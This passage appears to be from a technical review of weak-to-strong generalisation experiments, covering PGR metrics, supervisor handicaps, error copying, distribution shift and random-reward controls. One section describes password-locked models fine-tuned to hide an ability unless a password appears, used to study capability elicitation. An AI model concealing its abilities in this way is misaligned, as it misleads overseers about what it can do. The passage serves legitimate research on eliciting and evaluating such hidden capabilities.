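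If the ceiling run used as many correct labels as the supervisor, it would be another copy of the supervisor, and the expected gap would be zero. The student could still beat both. Zeinalpour and Najafi also consider a student with more features than its supervisor. In that setting, the scarcer of labels and features determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out.

There is some evidence that the number of labels matters in this way for real language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite work by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that the benefit of training on a weaker model's labels eventually disappears as the number of labels grows. But the models in that comparison differed greatly in capability. Nobody seems to have shown the equal-capability effect in language models, so a null result from equally capable models is expected, while a clear gain would be interesting.

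### Three different standards of success

A student can beat the labels it trained on, beat the best available supervisor, or match a student trained on correct labels. Li and Cai prove that none of these implies another. The first two are the same with a single supervisor, but they can differ when a researcher has several supervisors or combines their labels.

Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors, and the table shows the resulting squared errors. The student trained on correct labels has an error of 1, and the better supervisor has an error of 3.25.

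| Source of the student's labels | Error of the labels | Error of the student | Beats its own labels | Beats the better supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | No | No | −0.44 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | Yes | No | 0.29 |
| Weighted average (5/8 and 3/8) | 1.56 | 2.00 | No | Yes | −0.78 |

PGR ranks these three students in reverse order of accuracy. The student with the highest PGR has the largest error because its supervisor was so poor. The student with the lowest PGR has the smallest error, but the averaged labels had an even smaller one. None of the three matches the student trained on correct labels. A student with a perfect supervisor could match it, but its error of 1 would be worse than the supervisor's error of 0. The gap would be reversed, and PGR would be 1.

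Researchers can't choose among these supervisors from their predictions alone. If every correct answer in the example had the opposite sign, both supervisors and both students could make the same predictions as before, but supervisor 2 would be the better one. Researchers need some correct labels to tell the two situations apart.

### Choosing a different pair

The simplest way to get a gap is to use a smaller supervisor, a larger student or a different model family. Burns and colleagues did this in their image experiment, where an old classifier supervised two newer networks. That pair also avoided pretraining leakage, because the newer networks had never seen a class label. But results from a new pair apply only to that pair. If a researcher tries ten pairs and keeps the one with the widest gap, chance will have exaggerated that gap, so the researcher needs to measure it again on fresh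 items.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily make the student improve more. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that a strong model with 7 billion parameters gained significantly more from the replies of a 7-billion-parameter model than from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper measures improvement in win rate over the strong model's starting score, so the gains aren't comparable with PGR. The larger supervisor is also the better one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gap's size from the effect of reply quality.

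The paper also reports that larger strong models improve more, but its example compares a 3-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion one with a 1.5-billion-parameter model teaching a 3-billion one, so both the supervisor and the student change. The researchers looked into gap size because the method's average gain was slightly larger when models taught themselves (17.8 points) than when they taught stronger models (16.3 points). This difference came entirely from the Qwen models, which gained 22.7 points with self-teaching and 17.5 with a stronger student. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 12.8 and 15.1 points. A more informative experiment would vary the supervisor while holding the student fixed, then vary the student while holding the supervisor fixed, and report all the raw scores.

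### Handicapping the supervisor

A researcher who has to keep the same strong model can create a gap by weakening the supervisor. The supervisor could answer reading questions without seeing the passage, train on fewer examples, or use only some of the strong model's internal features. The researcher can then adjust the size of the gap and knows what causes it.

The SciQ supervisors mentioned earlier, which a student could imitate exactly, were linear classifiers. Burns and colleagues gave each one only the first k features of a medium-sized model's internal representation. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and labelled another 13,000 for a student that could use more of the features. The student improved little on its supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student was copying mistakes. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of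 the labels from a 300-feature supervisor. A student with all the features recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

However, this design makes failure more likely, because a student that has all of the supervisor's features can reproduce every mistake exactly, which is difficult for real models. Hiding the passage is less artificial, but the supervisor then lacks information rather than ability. By contrast, a person overseeing a superhuman model may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

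Researchers can also create the supervisor's errors themselves. Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. In different versions, they flipped random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the items on which the ceiling model was most or least confident. Student performance varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate. Researchers can therefore easily construct a gap that a student will close or one that it won't. A result from constructed errors has little bearing on human supervision unless people make similar errors.

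### Hiding an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) introduces a way to create a capability gap inside a single model. The method fine-tunes a language model to use an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Scoring the model with and without the password shows what it can do and what it does by default.

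A researcher could adapt this for a weak-to-strong experiment by training the locked model on a weak supervisor's labels, without the password, and measuring how much of the hidden ability returns. The ability is certain to be there, so if the student doesn't improve, the cause can't be an overestimated ceiling or a strong model that was never better than its supervisor.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden ability completely. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. But fine-tuning could be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, and a weak supervisor can't be expected to provide those.

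The lock is the unrealistic part, because fine-tuning has taught the model to conceal something it could already do on request, and a little more fine-tuning may undo that. An ability that a model has never displayed could be much harder to bring out. A positive result may therefore overstate how well weak supervision would work on such an ability. A failure is more worrying, since the model was known to have the ability and to show it when given the right prompt.

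### Putting a model between non-experts and experts

People can also serve as the weak supervisor. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a design now called sandwiching. The researcher picks a subject where a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get the model to perform as well as possible without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. In a weak-to-strong version, the non-experts would label the training data, and the experts would provide the correct answers for the ceiling run and the test.

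Bowman and colleagues (2022) carried out a simple form of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about long passages that they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without its help. This shows that non-experts can get useful information from a more knowledgeable model. The experiment doesn't measure weak-to-strong generalisation, because nobody trained a student on the participants' answers. The participants also improved by talking to the model, whereas a weak supervisor in the standard design labels the data alone.

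Burns and colleagues suggested checking their own findings by having third-graders supervise the strongest models. Human labels would be more realistic in one important way, since language models have learned from a lot of human writing and may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. But people cost far more than models, differ from one another, and get tired or look things up. The researcher has to measure the human supervisors' accuracy on the same test as the model's, or the capability gap is only an assumption. The design also needs experts who are still more reliable than the model, so it can't test the case that motivates it, in which nobody knows the correct answers.

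## When the conditions are sound and the student still fails

Suppose a supervisor scores 70% on a balanced two-way task, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels. On a test of 5,000 items, the student scores 70%. This null result is informative because the supervisor is far above chance, there are 20 points to recover, and the 90% ceiling is well short of a perfect score. Weak supervision failed for this student and this training method, but the three scores aren't enough to explain why, since students with very different faults can all score 70%.

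### Corrected errors and new errors

A student's score can differ from its supervisor's only if the two answer some items differently. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student repeats, and q the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. On a two-way task, a student that rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one, so it corrects a share (1 − a)(1 − q) of all test items. It also gets a share a(1 − p) wrong that the supervisor got right. The difference is the student's gain:

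gain = (1 − a)(1 − q) − a(1 − p)

The table gives invented figures for four students of a supervisor with 70% accuracy.

| Student | p | q | Errors corrected (points) | New errors (points) | Gain (points) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its supervisor | 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 98.6% |
| Corrections and new errors cancel | 0.90 | 0.767 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 86% |
| Recovers half the gap | 0.95 | 0.55 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 83% |
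| Does worse than its supervisor | 0.85 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 10.5 | −3 | 82% |

The first two students have the same score. One has learned to predict its supervisor's answers and needs a training method that discourages copying. The other has corrected nearly a quarter of its supervisor's mistakes but gets wrong a tenth of the questions the supervisor got right, so the researcher should look at where these new errors fall. If they are mostly in one topic, the student may be bad at that topic. If they are scattered, the training may be unstable or there may be too few labels.

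Overall agreement is a poor guide to success. The student that recovered half the gap agrees with its supervisor on 83% of items, and the one that got worse agrees on 82%. Researchers therefore need to report p and q separately.

A student is more accurate than its supervisor only if (1 − q)/(1 − p) is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the supervisor's accuracy, and 1 − q and 1 − p are the rates at which the student rejects the supervisor's wrong and right answers. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student has to reject wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it rejects right ones. At 90% accuracy, it has to do so at more than 9 times the rate, because there are more right answers to lose. If a task has more than two options, the student can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so 1 − q has to be replaced by the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that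 the student corrects.

The two kinds of null also differ in precision. When the gain is zero, its paired standard error is √(D/n), where D is the share of the n items on which student and supervisor disagree. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points for the copying student and 1.2 points for the student whose changes cancel out.

### Copying during training

A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary students often agreed noticeably more than that on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, so those students must have repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes.

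This copying developed as training went on. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first, then started falling well before the end of the first pass through the training data. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout. The students whose accuracy fell had not yet seen any example twice, so they were overfitting to the way the supervisor tends to go wrong rather than memorising particular examples.

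Burns and colleagues estimated how much PGR students lose by training past their best step, which they found by scoring each student on correct labels. PGR at that step was about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training on reward modelling, and 15 points higher on language tasks. A real overseer couldn't find the best step without correct labels. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks doesn't require them, but on language tasks it gave a PGR about 10 points below that of the best step. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the estimate a little. If the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 20 points of accuracy, 5 percentage points of PGR is only one point of accuracy, so luck could account for part of the reward-modelling figure.

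Their most successful remedy on language tasks was the confidence-strengthening loss. It adds a second target to the usual one:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives its target a low probability. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. A cut-off turns the student's probabilities into "yes" or "no" answers. It is set so that half of each batch comes out as "yes", which relies on knowing that the classes are balanced.

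This loss raised PGR and reduced agreement mainly on the items that the supervisor got wrong, so q fell more than p. It also made it less important when training stopped. For widely separated models, stopping at the best step gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than stopping on weak labels with ordinary training, but only about 5 points higher with the new loss. Burns and colleagues got no significant improvement from several standard defences against overfitting, including weight decay, dropout and LoRA, although they didn't tune these thoroughly.

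In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, despite having more capacity to fit those errors. They suggest that pretrained models fit the errors of other pretrained models poorly when fine-tuning data is limited. If so, their results may overstate how well future models will avoid copying human errors, because those models could be much better at predicting them.

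### Errors that are easy to copy

How soon a student starts copying the supervisor's errors depends on which items the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues built label sets of equal accuracy by flipping correct labels, and tracked each student's agreement with the labels during training. With labels from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and then learned the errors. When all the errors were on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to detect, the student overfitted much faster. With random flips, performance often improved throughout training.

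Copying was easiest in the experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still produced a real improvement on several tasks.

This is an extreme case of copying, because the student could read the supervisor's verdict on test items as well as training items. An ordinary student has to predict that verdict from the item alone.

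### Why disagreement alone does not prove a gain

If copying causes failure, a student that disagrees with its supervisor might seem likely to be better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for regression, where models predict numbers:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

All three quantities are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof treats each model as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points as the error of one measured against the other:

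1. The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.
2. Training picks the function in this set that is closest to the supervisor.
3. The correct function is also in the set, and so is the whole straight line from the student to it. No point on that line is closer to the supervisor than the student is, so the line must leave the student at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the direction of the supervisor.
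4. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging gives the inequality.

Two of these steps are unrealistic. Step 2 assumes unlimited weak labels and perfect optimisation, and step 3 assumes a student that can represent the correct answers exactly. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version without these requirements, but it adds error terms to the right-hand side. One term grows with √ε, where ε is the error of the best function available to the student, so an ε of 0.01 contributes roughly 0.1. Others shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. If the terms add up to more than the disagreement, the student may be worse than its supervisor. In the researchers' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain was still close to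 the disagreement.

One supervisor from Li and Cai's two-supervisor example shows that the same disagreement can accompany either a gain or a loss. Each item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. Their disagreement is the average of v², which is 1.

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Disagreement | Gain |
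|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(½u + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |

In the first case, the supervisor has the wrong sign on v, so the student benefits from ignoring it. In the second case, v is the part the supervisor has exactly right. Each model makes the same predictions in both cases. Li and Cai prove that any method of judging whether the student gained, if it uses no correct labels, will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

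On a two-way classification task, if the student disagrees with its supervisor on a share D of the items and is right on a share r of those, its gain in accuracy over the supervisor is D(2r − 1). A student that disagrees on 14% of items could therefore score anywhere from 14 points below its supervisor to 14 points above.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the correct answer. Ordinary classifiers, which convert their outputs into probabilities, generally violate the convexity assumption. The new inequality holds on average over training runs, so an individual student can still do worse, and it guarantees an average gain only if a leftover term is smaller than the disagreement. For squared error, that term depends on the student's own error and on its distance from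 the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Researchers need correct labels to measure the student's error and generally can't compute the distance, so the theorem is more useful for explaining gains than for predicting them.

### Too many weak labels

A student with enough capacity will copy its supervisor more completely as the number of weak labels grows. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues observed this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) with language models trained from scratch to reproduce another model's next-token predictions. In one experiment, they trained students larger than their supervisor on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens.

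The larger students predicted real text better than their supervisor only within a limited range of training set sizes. With more data than that, their loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger model can represent everything its supervisor computes, so with enough examples it ends up producing the same outputs on every input. They don't explain why the students were better before that point.

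A researcher who ran only the largest of these experiments would have seen a null result and could have concluded that the pair was incapable of weak-to-strong generalisation. Training students on a quarter of the labels and on half of them would reveal the mistake, because those students would score higher. But copying may take over at a quite different number of labels in fine-tuning, where the student starts with abilities of its own and sees far less data.

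More labels can also help in theory, as they do in the linear models of Zeinalpour and Najafi when the student has fewer features than labels. Busbridge and colleagues suggest training first on a supervisor's predictions and later switching to ordinary training, but they did not test this. The switch is easy in language modelling because the text contains the correct next token. In a weak-to-strong experiment, it would mean giving the student correct labels.

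### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

The experiments above mostly use a supervisor that labels the same kind of data it trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors that label unfamiliar data. AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then labelled corrupted ones for its student, a DINO ResNet-50. This pair had a PGR of 74% on unmodified photographs, but the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

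That count is an average over two sets of runs, one with the original AlexNet and one with five versions whose final layer the researchers had retrained with different random seeds. The table shows four of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Supervisor (%), first set | Ceiling (%), first set | PGR, first set | PGR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 42.7 | 58.6 | 40% | 17% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 10% | −4% |
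| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9% | −8% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2 | 37.1 | −2% | −2% |

PGR was negative for 6 corruptions in the first set and 14 in the second. In all six cases from the first set, the supervisor's accuracy was below 11%. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but it leaves few correct labels per class, so these failures resemble those of near-chance supervisors. The losses were also small in absolute terms, under 2 points even for glass blur. For fog in the second set, the published accuracies show a slight gain but the published PGR is negative, so one of them must be wrong. If the accuracies are right, the count of 11 falls to 10.

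Stronger evidence comes from three datasets in which the shift occurs naturally. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue images, and the supervisor had trained on images from different hospitals. The supervisor scored 66.9%, the student 67.8% and the ceiling model 97.9%, so the student gained only 0.9 of 31 possible points even though its supervisor was well above chance. On satellite images, where the shift was between time periods, the student scored 25.7%, below its supervisor's 26.2%, and the ceiling was 59.7%. The average PGR over the three datasets was 1.8%. With the same pair of models, AlexNet supervising DINO ViT-B/8, PGR on unshifted ImageNet was about 61%.

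Part of the gap in the shifted experiments arises because the ceiling model trained on correct labels for the new kind of image, while the supervisor had never seen such images in training. Training another supervisor on the new images would show how much of the gap comes from this unfamiliarity and how much from AlexNet being a weaker model.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors that differ only in their random seeds. The student first trains on items that all the supervisors label the same way, then on a weighted mixture of their labels. Training adjusts the mixture weights along with the student. It uses no correct labels to set these weights, but the most accurate supervisor usually ends up with the largest one.

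| Method | Average PGR on the three shifted datasets |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 1.8% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 10.4% |
| Three supervisors, learned weights | 14.3% |
| Learned weights, starting with agreed items (RAVEN) | 16.1% |

More than half of the improvement comes from simply averaging three supervisors. Even with RAVEN, average accuracy was 51.5%, while the ceiling was 81.2%. On the corrupted photographs, PGR with RAVEN was negative for only 2 of 19 corruptions, but many of the positive values were below 1%. Reweighting can't remove an error that all the supervisors share, and supervisors that differ only in their seeds probably have many errors in common.

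Some of the paper's text results fail the checks from earlier sections. On one set of medical exam questions, RAVEN had a PGR of 42.6% with a 7-billion-parameter student, but the student gained only 0.8 points over its supervisor. The supervisor scored 25.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing if the questions had four options, and the ceiling was only 27.6%.

### Mismatched group proportions

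A spurious correlation is a link between a label and a feature that doesn't determine it. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to classify the background instead of the animal. It will then tend to fail on the minority group, such as cows in deserts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data differs from its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student.

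Their theory covers linear regression with many features and many examples. Let l be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, u the share in the student's data, and t the share in the test. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, the student's gain is proportional to

(k − 1) + m × [(t − l)² − (u − l)²]

Here k is at least 2 and rises as the supervisor's representation of the background becomes more complex. The value m measures how clearly the two groups differ. The first term is the student's advantage from representing the task more efficiently. If the proportions match, u equals l and the gain is always positive.

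In an example from Liu and colleagues, the supervisor's data is 40% minority, the student's is 10%, and the test is balanced. The bracketed term in the formula is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so with k = 2 the student does worse than its supervisor whenever m is above 12.5. Changing the student's data to 40% minority would prevent the loss, but collecting more weak labels of the same kind wouldn't, because the formula already assumes they are plentiful.

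The formula also implies that balancing the student's data can reduce its gain over the supervisor if the supervisor's data was unbalanced. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of vision models on each of four image datasets, including one of waterbirds and landbirds against land or water backgrounds. When the supervisor's data was balanced, adding minority images to the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. When the supervisor's data had the original imbalance, with a minority share of 5% or less, raising the minority share in the student's data from that level to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40 cases. These counts support the predicted direction, but they don't show how often students fell below their supervisors, because a reduced gain can still be positive.

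A mismatch like this could also produce a null result if gains on one group cancel losses on the other. If 90% of the test items belong to the majority group, a student that gains 1 point on those and loses 9 points on the minority group has an overall gain of zero. Calculating p and q separately for each group would reveal this, provided the researcher knows which items belong to which group.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the items on which the student is most confident and train it again on the weak labels for those items. The second round uses generalised cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less severely than ordinary cross-entropy does. They tested the method in two settings, one with balanced data for the supervisor and unbalanced data for the student, and the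 other with the reverse. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The mean improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, a set of images of objects with altered backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21.1% on the bird dataset and by 3.8% and 7.7% on two others. These percentages are relative to the ordinary student's accuracy, so a 10% improvement would raise 60% to 66%.

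Selecting confident items seems to matter more than changing the loss. Using all the items lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Burns and colleagues had tried generalised cross-entropy and found no improvement. When the supervisor's data is unbalanced and the student's is balanced, selection also tends to remove minority images from the student's data, which brings its proportions closer to the supervisor's. Liu and colleagues tested the method only under large mismatches, so it may help less when the proportions already match.

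## Control runs and an order of checks

Control runs distinguish between faults that produce the same supervisor, student and ceiling scores. Each run changes what the strong model learns from, and the researcher can predict what result it should give in a working experiment.

### The zero-shot baseline

The zero-shot baseline is the strong model's score from prompting alone, with no training on labels. Measuring it takes almost no compute and shows how well the student did before training. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% zero-shot, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% after training has a PGR of 0.5, although training didn't improve its score. A student that scores 62% has a PGR of 0.07, which looks like a slight success, but training lowered its score by 13 points.

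A clear drop below the baseline is strong evidence of a real failure, because the model could do better before training. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, some models trained on easy puzzles fell slightly below this baseline on the hardest puzzles. Wrong labels couldn't have caused the drop, because the experiment used only correct labels.

A poor prompt makes the baseline too low. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-500. It solved 49.4% of the problems with its official prompt and 64.4% when they made every answer begin with a sentence promising to use Python. A researcher who started from the lower figure could credit training with a 15-point gain that a better prompt produces without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given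 a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step.

### Shuffled weak labels

For this control, the researcher shuffles the supervisor's labels among the training items. This preserves the balance of "yes" and "no" and the spread of confidence, but removes any connection between a label and its item. The difference in performance between the ordinary student and the shuffled-label student estimates how much the supervisor's answers contributed.

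Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the zero-shot baseline is 65%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, so PGR is 0.67. If the shuffled-label student scores 66%, the supervisor's answers account for nearly all of the improvement. If it scores 79%, the training procedure itself brought out the ability, and almost any labels would have produced a similar score.

The shuffled-label control has to use the same training method and number of steps as the main run. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best prediction for shuffled labels is the same probability on every item, so a long run pushes the student towards chance. A short run may only teach the answer format, which can leave the score at or above the zero-shot baseline.

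One shuffle of the weak labels may not be enough. One method in the study by Wen and colleagues first finds a direction in the strong model's internal activations that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones, without using any labels. It then uses the weak labels to choose which end of that direction means "right". If a method used the labels only for that choice, shuffling them would make the choice random. The method's score might be 90% after one shuffle and 10% after the next, so the researcher should run several shuffles and look at each result as well as the average.

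### Gains from random rewards

Experiments in reinforcement learning show that it isn't safe to assume shuffled labels will leave a student no better than it was. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Normally the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Shao and colleagues tried less and less informative rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

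| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on Math-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced a gain 74% as large as the gain from correct rewards. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

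Part of the Math-500 gain comes from the low starting score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, mentions criticism that the real baseline is about 64.3%. From that baseline, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2, assuming the better evaluation wouldn't also raise the trained models' scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, likewise found that training mostly brought the model back to the score it already had without its chat template, the standard markup around each question. Researchers have offered three explanations for any remaining gain.

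One check is for contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems in training. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each Math-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. The correct rewards in that experiment also gave partial credit for close answers, so it differs from the Math-500 experiments in more than contamination.

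Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the correct answers on Math-500, but its predictions of the full text got worse. Llama got worse at predicting both the answers and the full text. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated tests by scaling the activity of particular neurons. Qwen improved only marginally on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that it had learned to present its answers better.

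A second explanation is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, the training algorithm that Shao and colleagues used. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so coin-toss rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, and the changes should cancel. But clipping stops reinforcing a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has grown by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never limits the second token's growth. The changes therefore no longer cancel exactly, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

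Qwen often writes Python code in its answers, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were right roughly twice as often as those without. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplified this tendency, which grew from 65% of answers to over 90%. When they removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on a similar Qwen model. Under random rewards, two algorithms without clipping left performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

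Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because the larger signal has no consistent direction under random rewards, so a small but steady correction could still add up over many steps.

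Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, prior ability. Suppose n of a model's G sampled answers are right. Correct rewards would push the model towards those answers, and random rewards remove n(G − n)/G of that push on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so random rewards do less damage to a strong model. However, n(G − n)/G is also the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the formula explains why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

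Their experiments are more convincing. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on Math-500 in 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The gains are therefore not limited to Qwen, though Chen and colleagues say that both models this one was derived from showed signs of contamination on the test. *Mirage or Method?* also concludes that such gains depend on whether the model can already solve the task given several attempts.

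The strongest evidence against contamination as a complete explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its development. The version from the end of general pretraining started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random rewards. A version from early in the next stage, which used more carefully selected data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

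Mao and colleagues also trained both versions on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more, so the quality of the sampled answers can't fully explain the difference. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5% if the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. But across 12 versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

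*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the cause as an open question because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since a model is already likely to produce both memorised answers and good working habits, and clipping could strengthen either. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on Math-500, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems.

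A student can improve under a supervisor that provides no information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that rewards set by independent coin tosses give the model no information about which answers are correct. If someone replaced the entire answer key, every possible training run would be just as likely as before. The proof no longer applies once a researcher uses test scores to pick the best seed, because that choice depends on the correct answers.

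A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that the supervisor taught the student anything. A null result can also come from a harmful supervisor, if the student would have improved more with shuffled labels. Large gains from shuffled labels seem less likely in ordinary fine-tuning, where the student trains directly on the wrong answers, than in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a random-reward baseline and test more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

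### Flipped labels and printed verdicts

In the flipped-label control, the student trains on correct labels, with enough of them flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The test, suggested earlier for near-chance supervisors, is also useful when the supervisor is well above chance.

If the flipped-label student does well and the ordinary student doesn't, the problem is which items the supervisor gets wrong. If neither does well, the labels are too few or too noisy, or something is wrong with the student's training. If both do equally well, the pattern of the supervisor's errors does no extra harm.

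The remaining control includes the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, both in training and on the test. This should bring PGR down to about zero, as it did in 2023. If the student still scores well above its supervisor, it isn't fitting the weak labels. The learning rate may be too low, the labels may be attached to the wrong items, or the software may be cutting off the prompt before the verdict.

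When the original result is already null, the student's agreement with its supervisor is more useful than its score. If the student agrees with its supervisor as often without the printed verdict as with it, the student was already copying almost everything. If agreement rises sharply when the verdict is printed, the original student had a problem other than copying.

### The order of checks

The first checks below are for faults that would make every later measurement meaningless. The first four don't need a student, so a researcher can run them before the main experiment.

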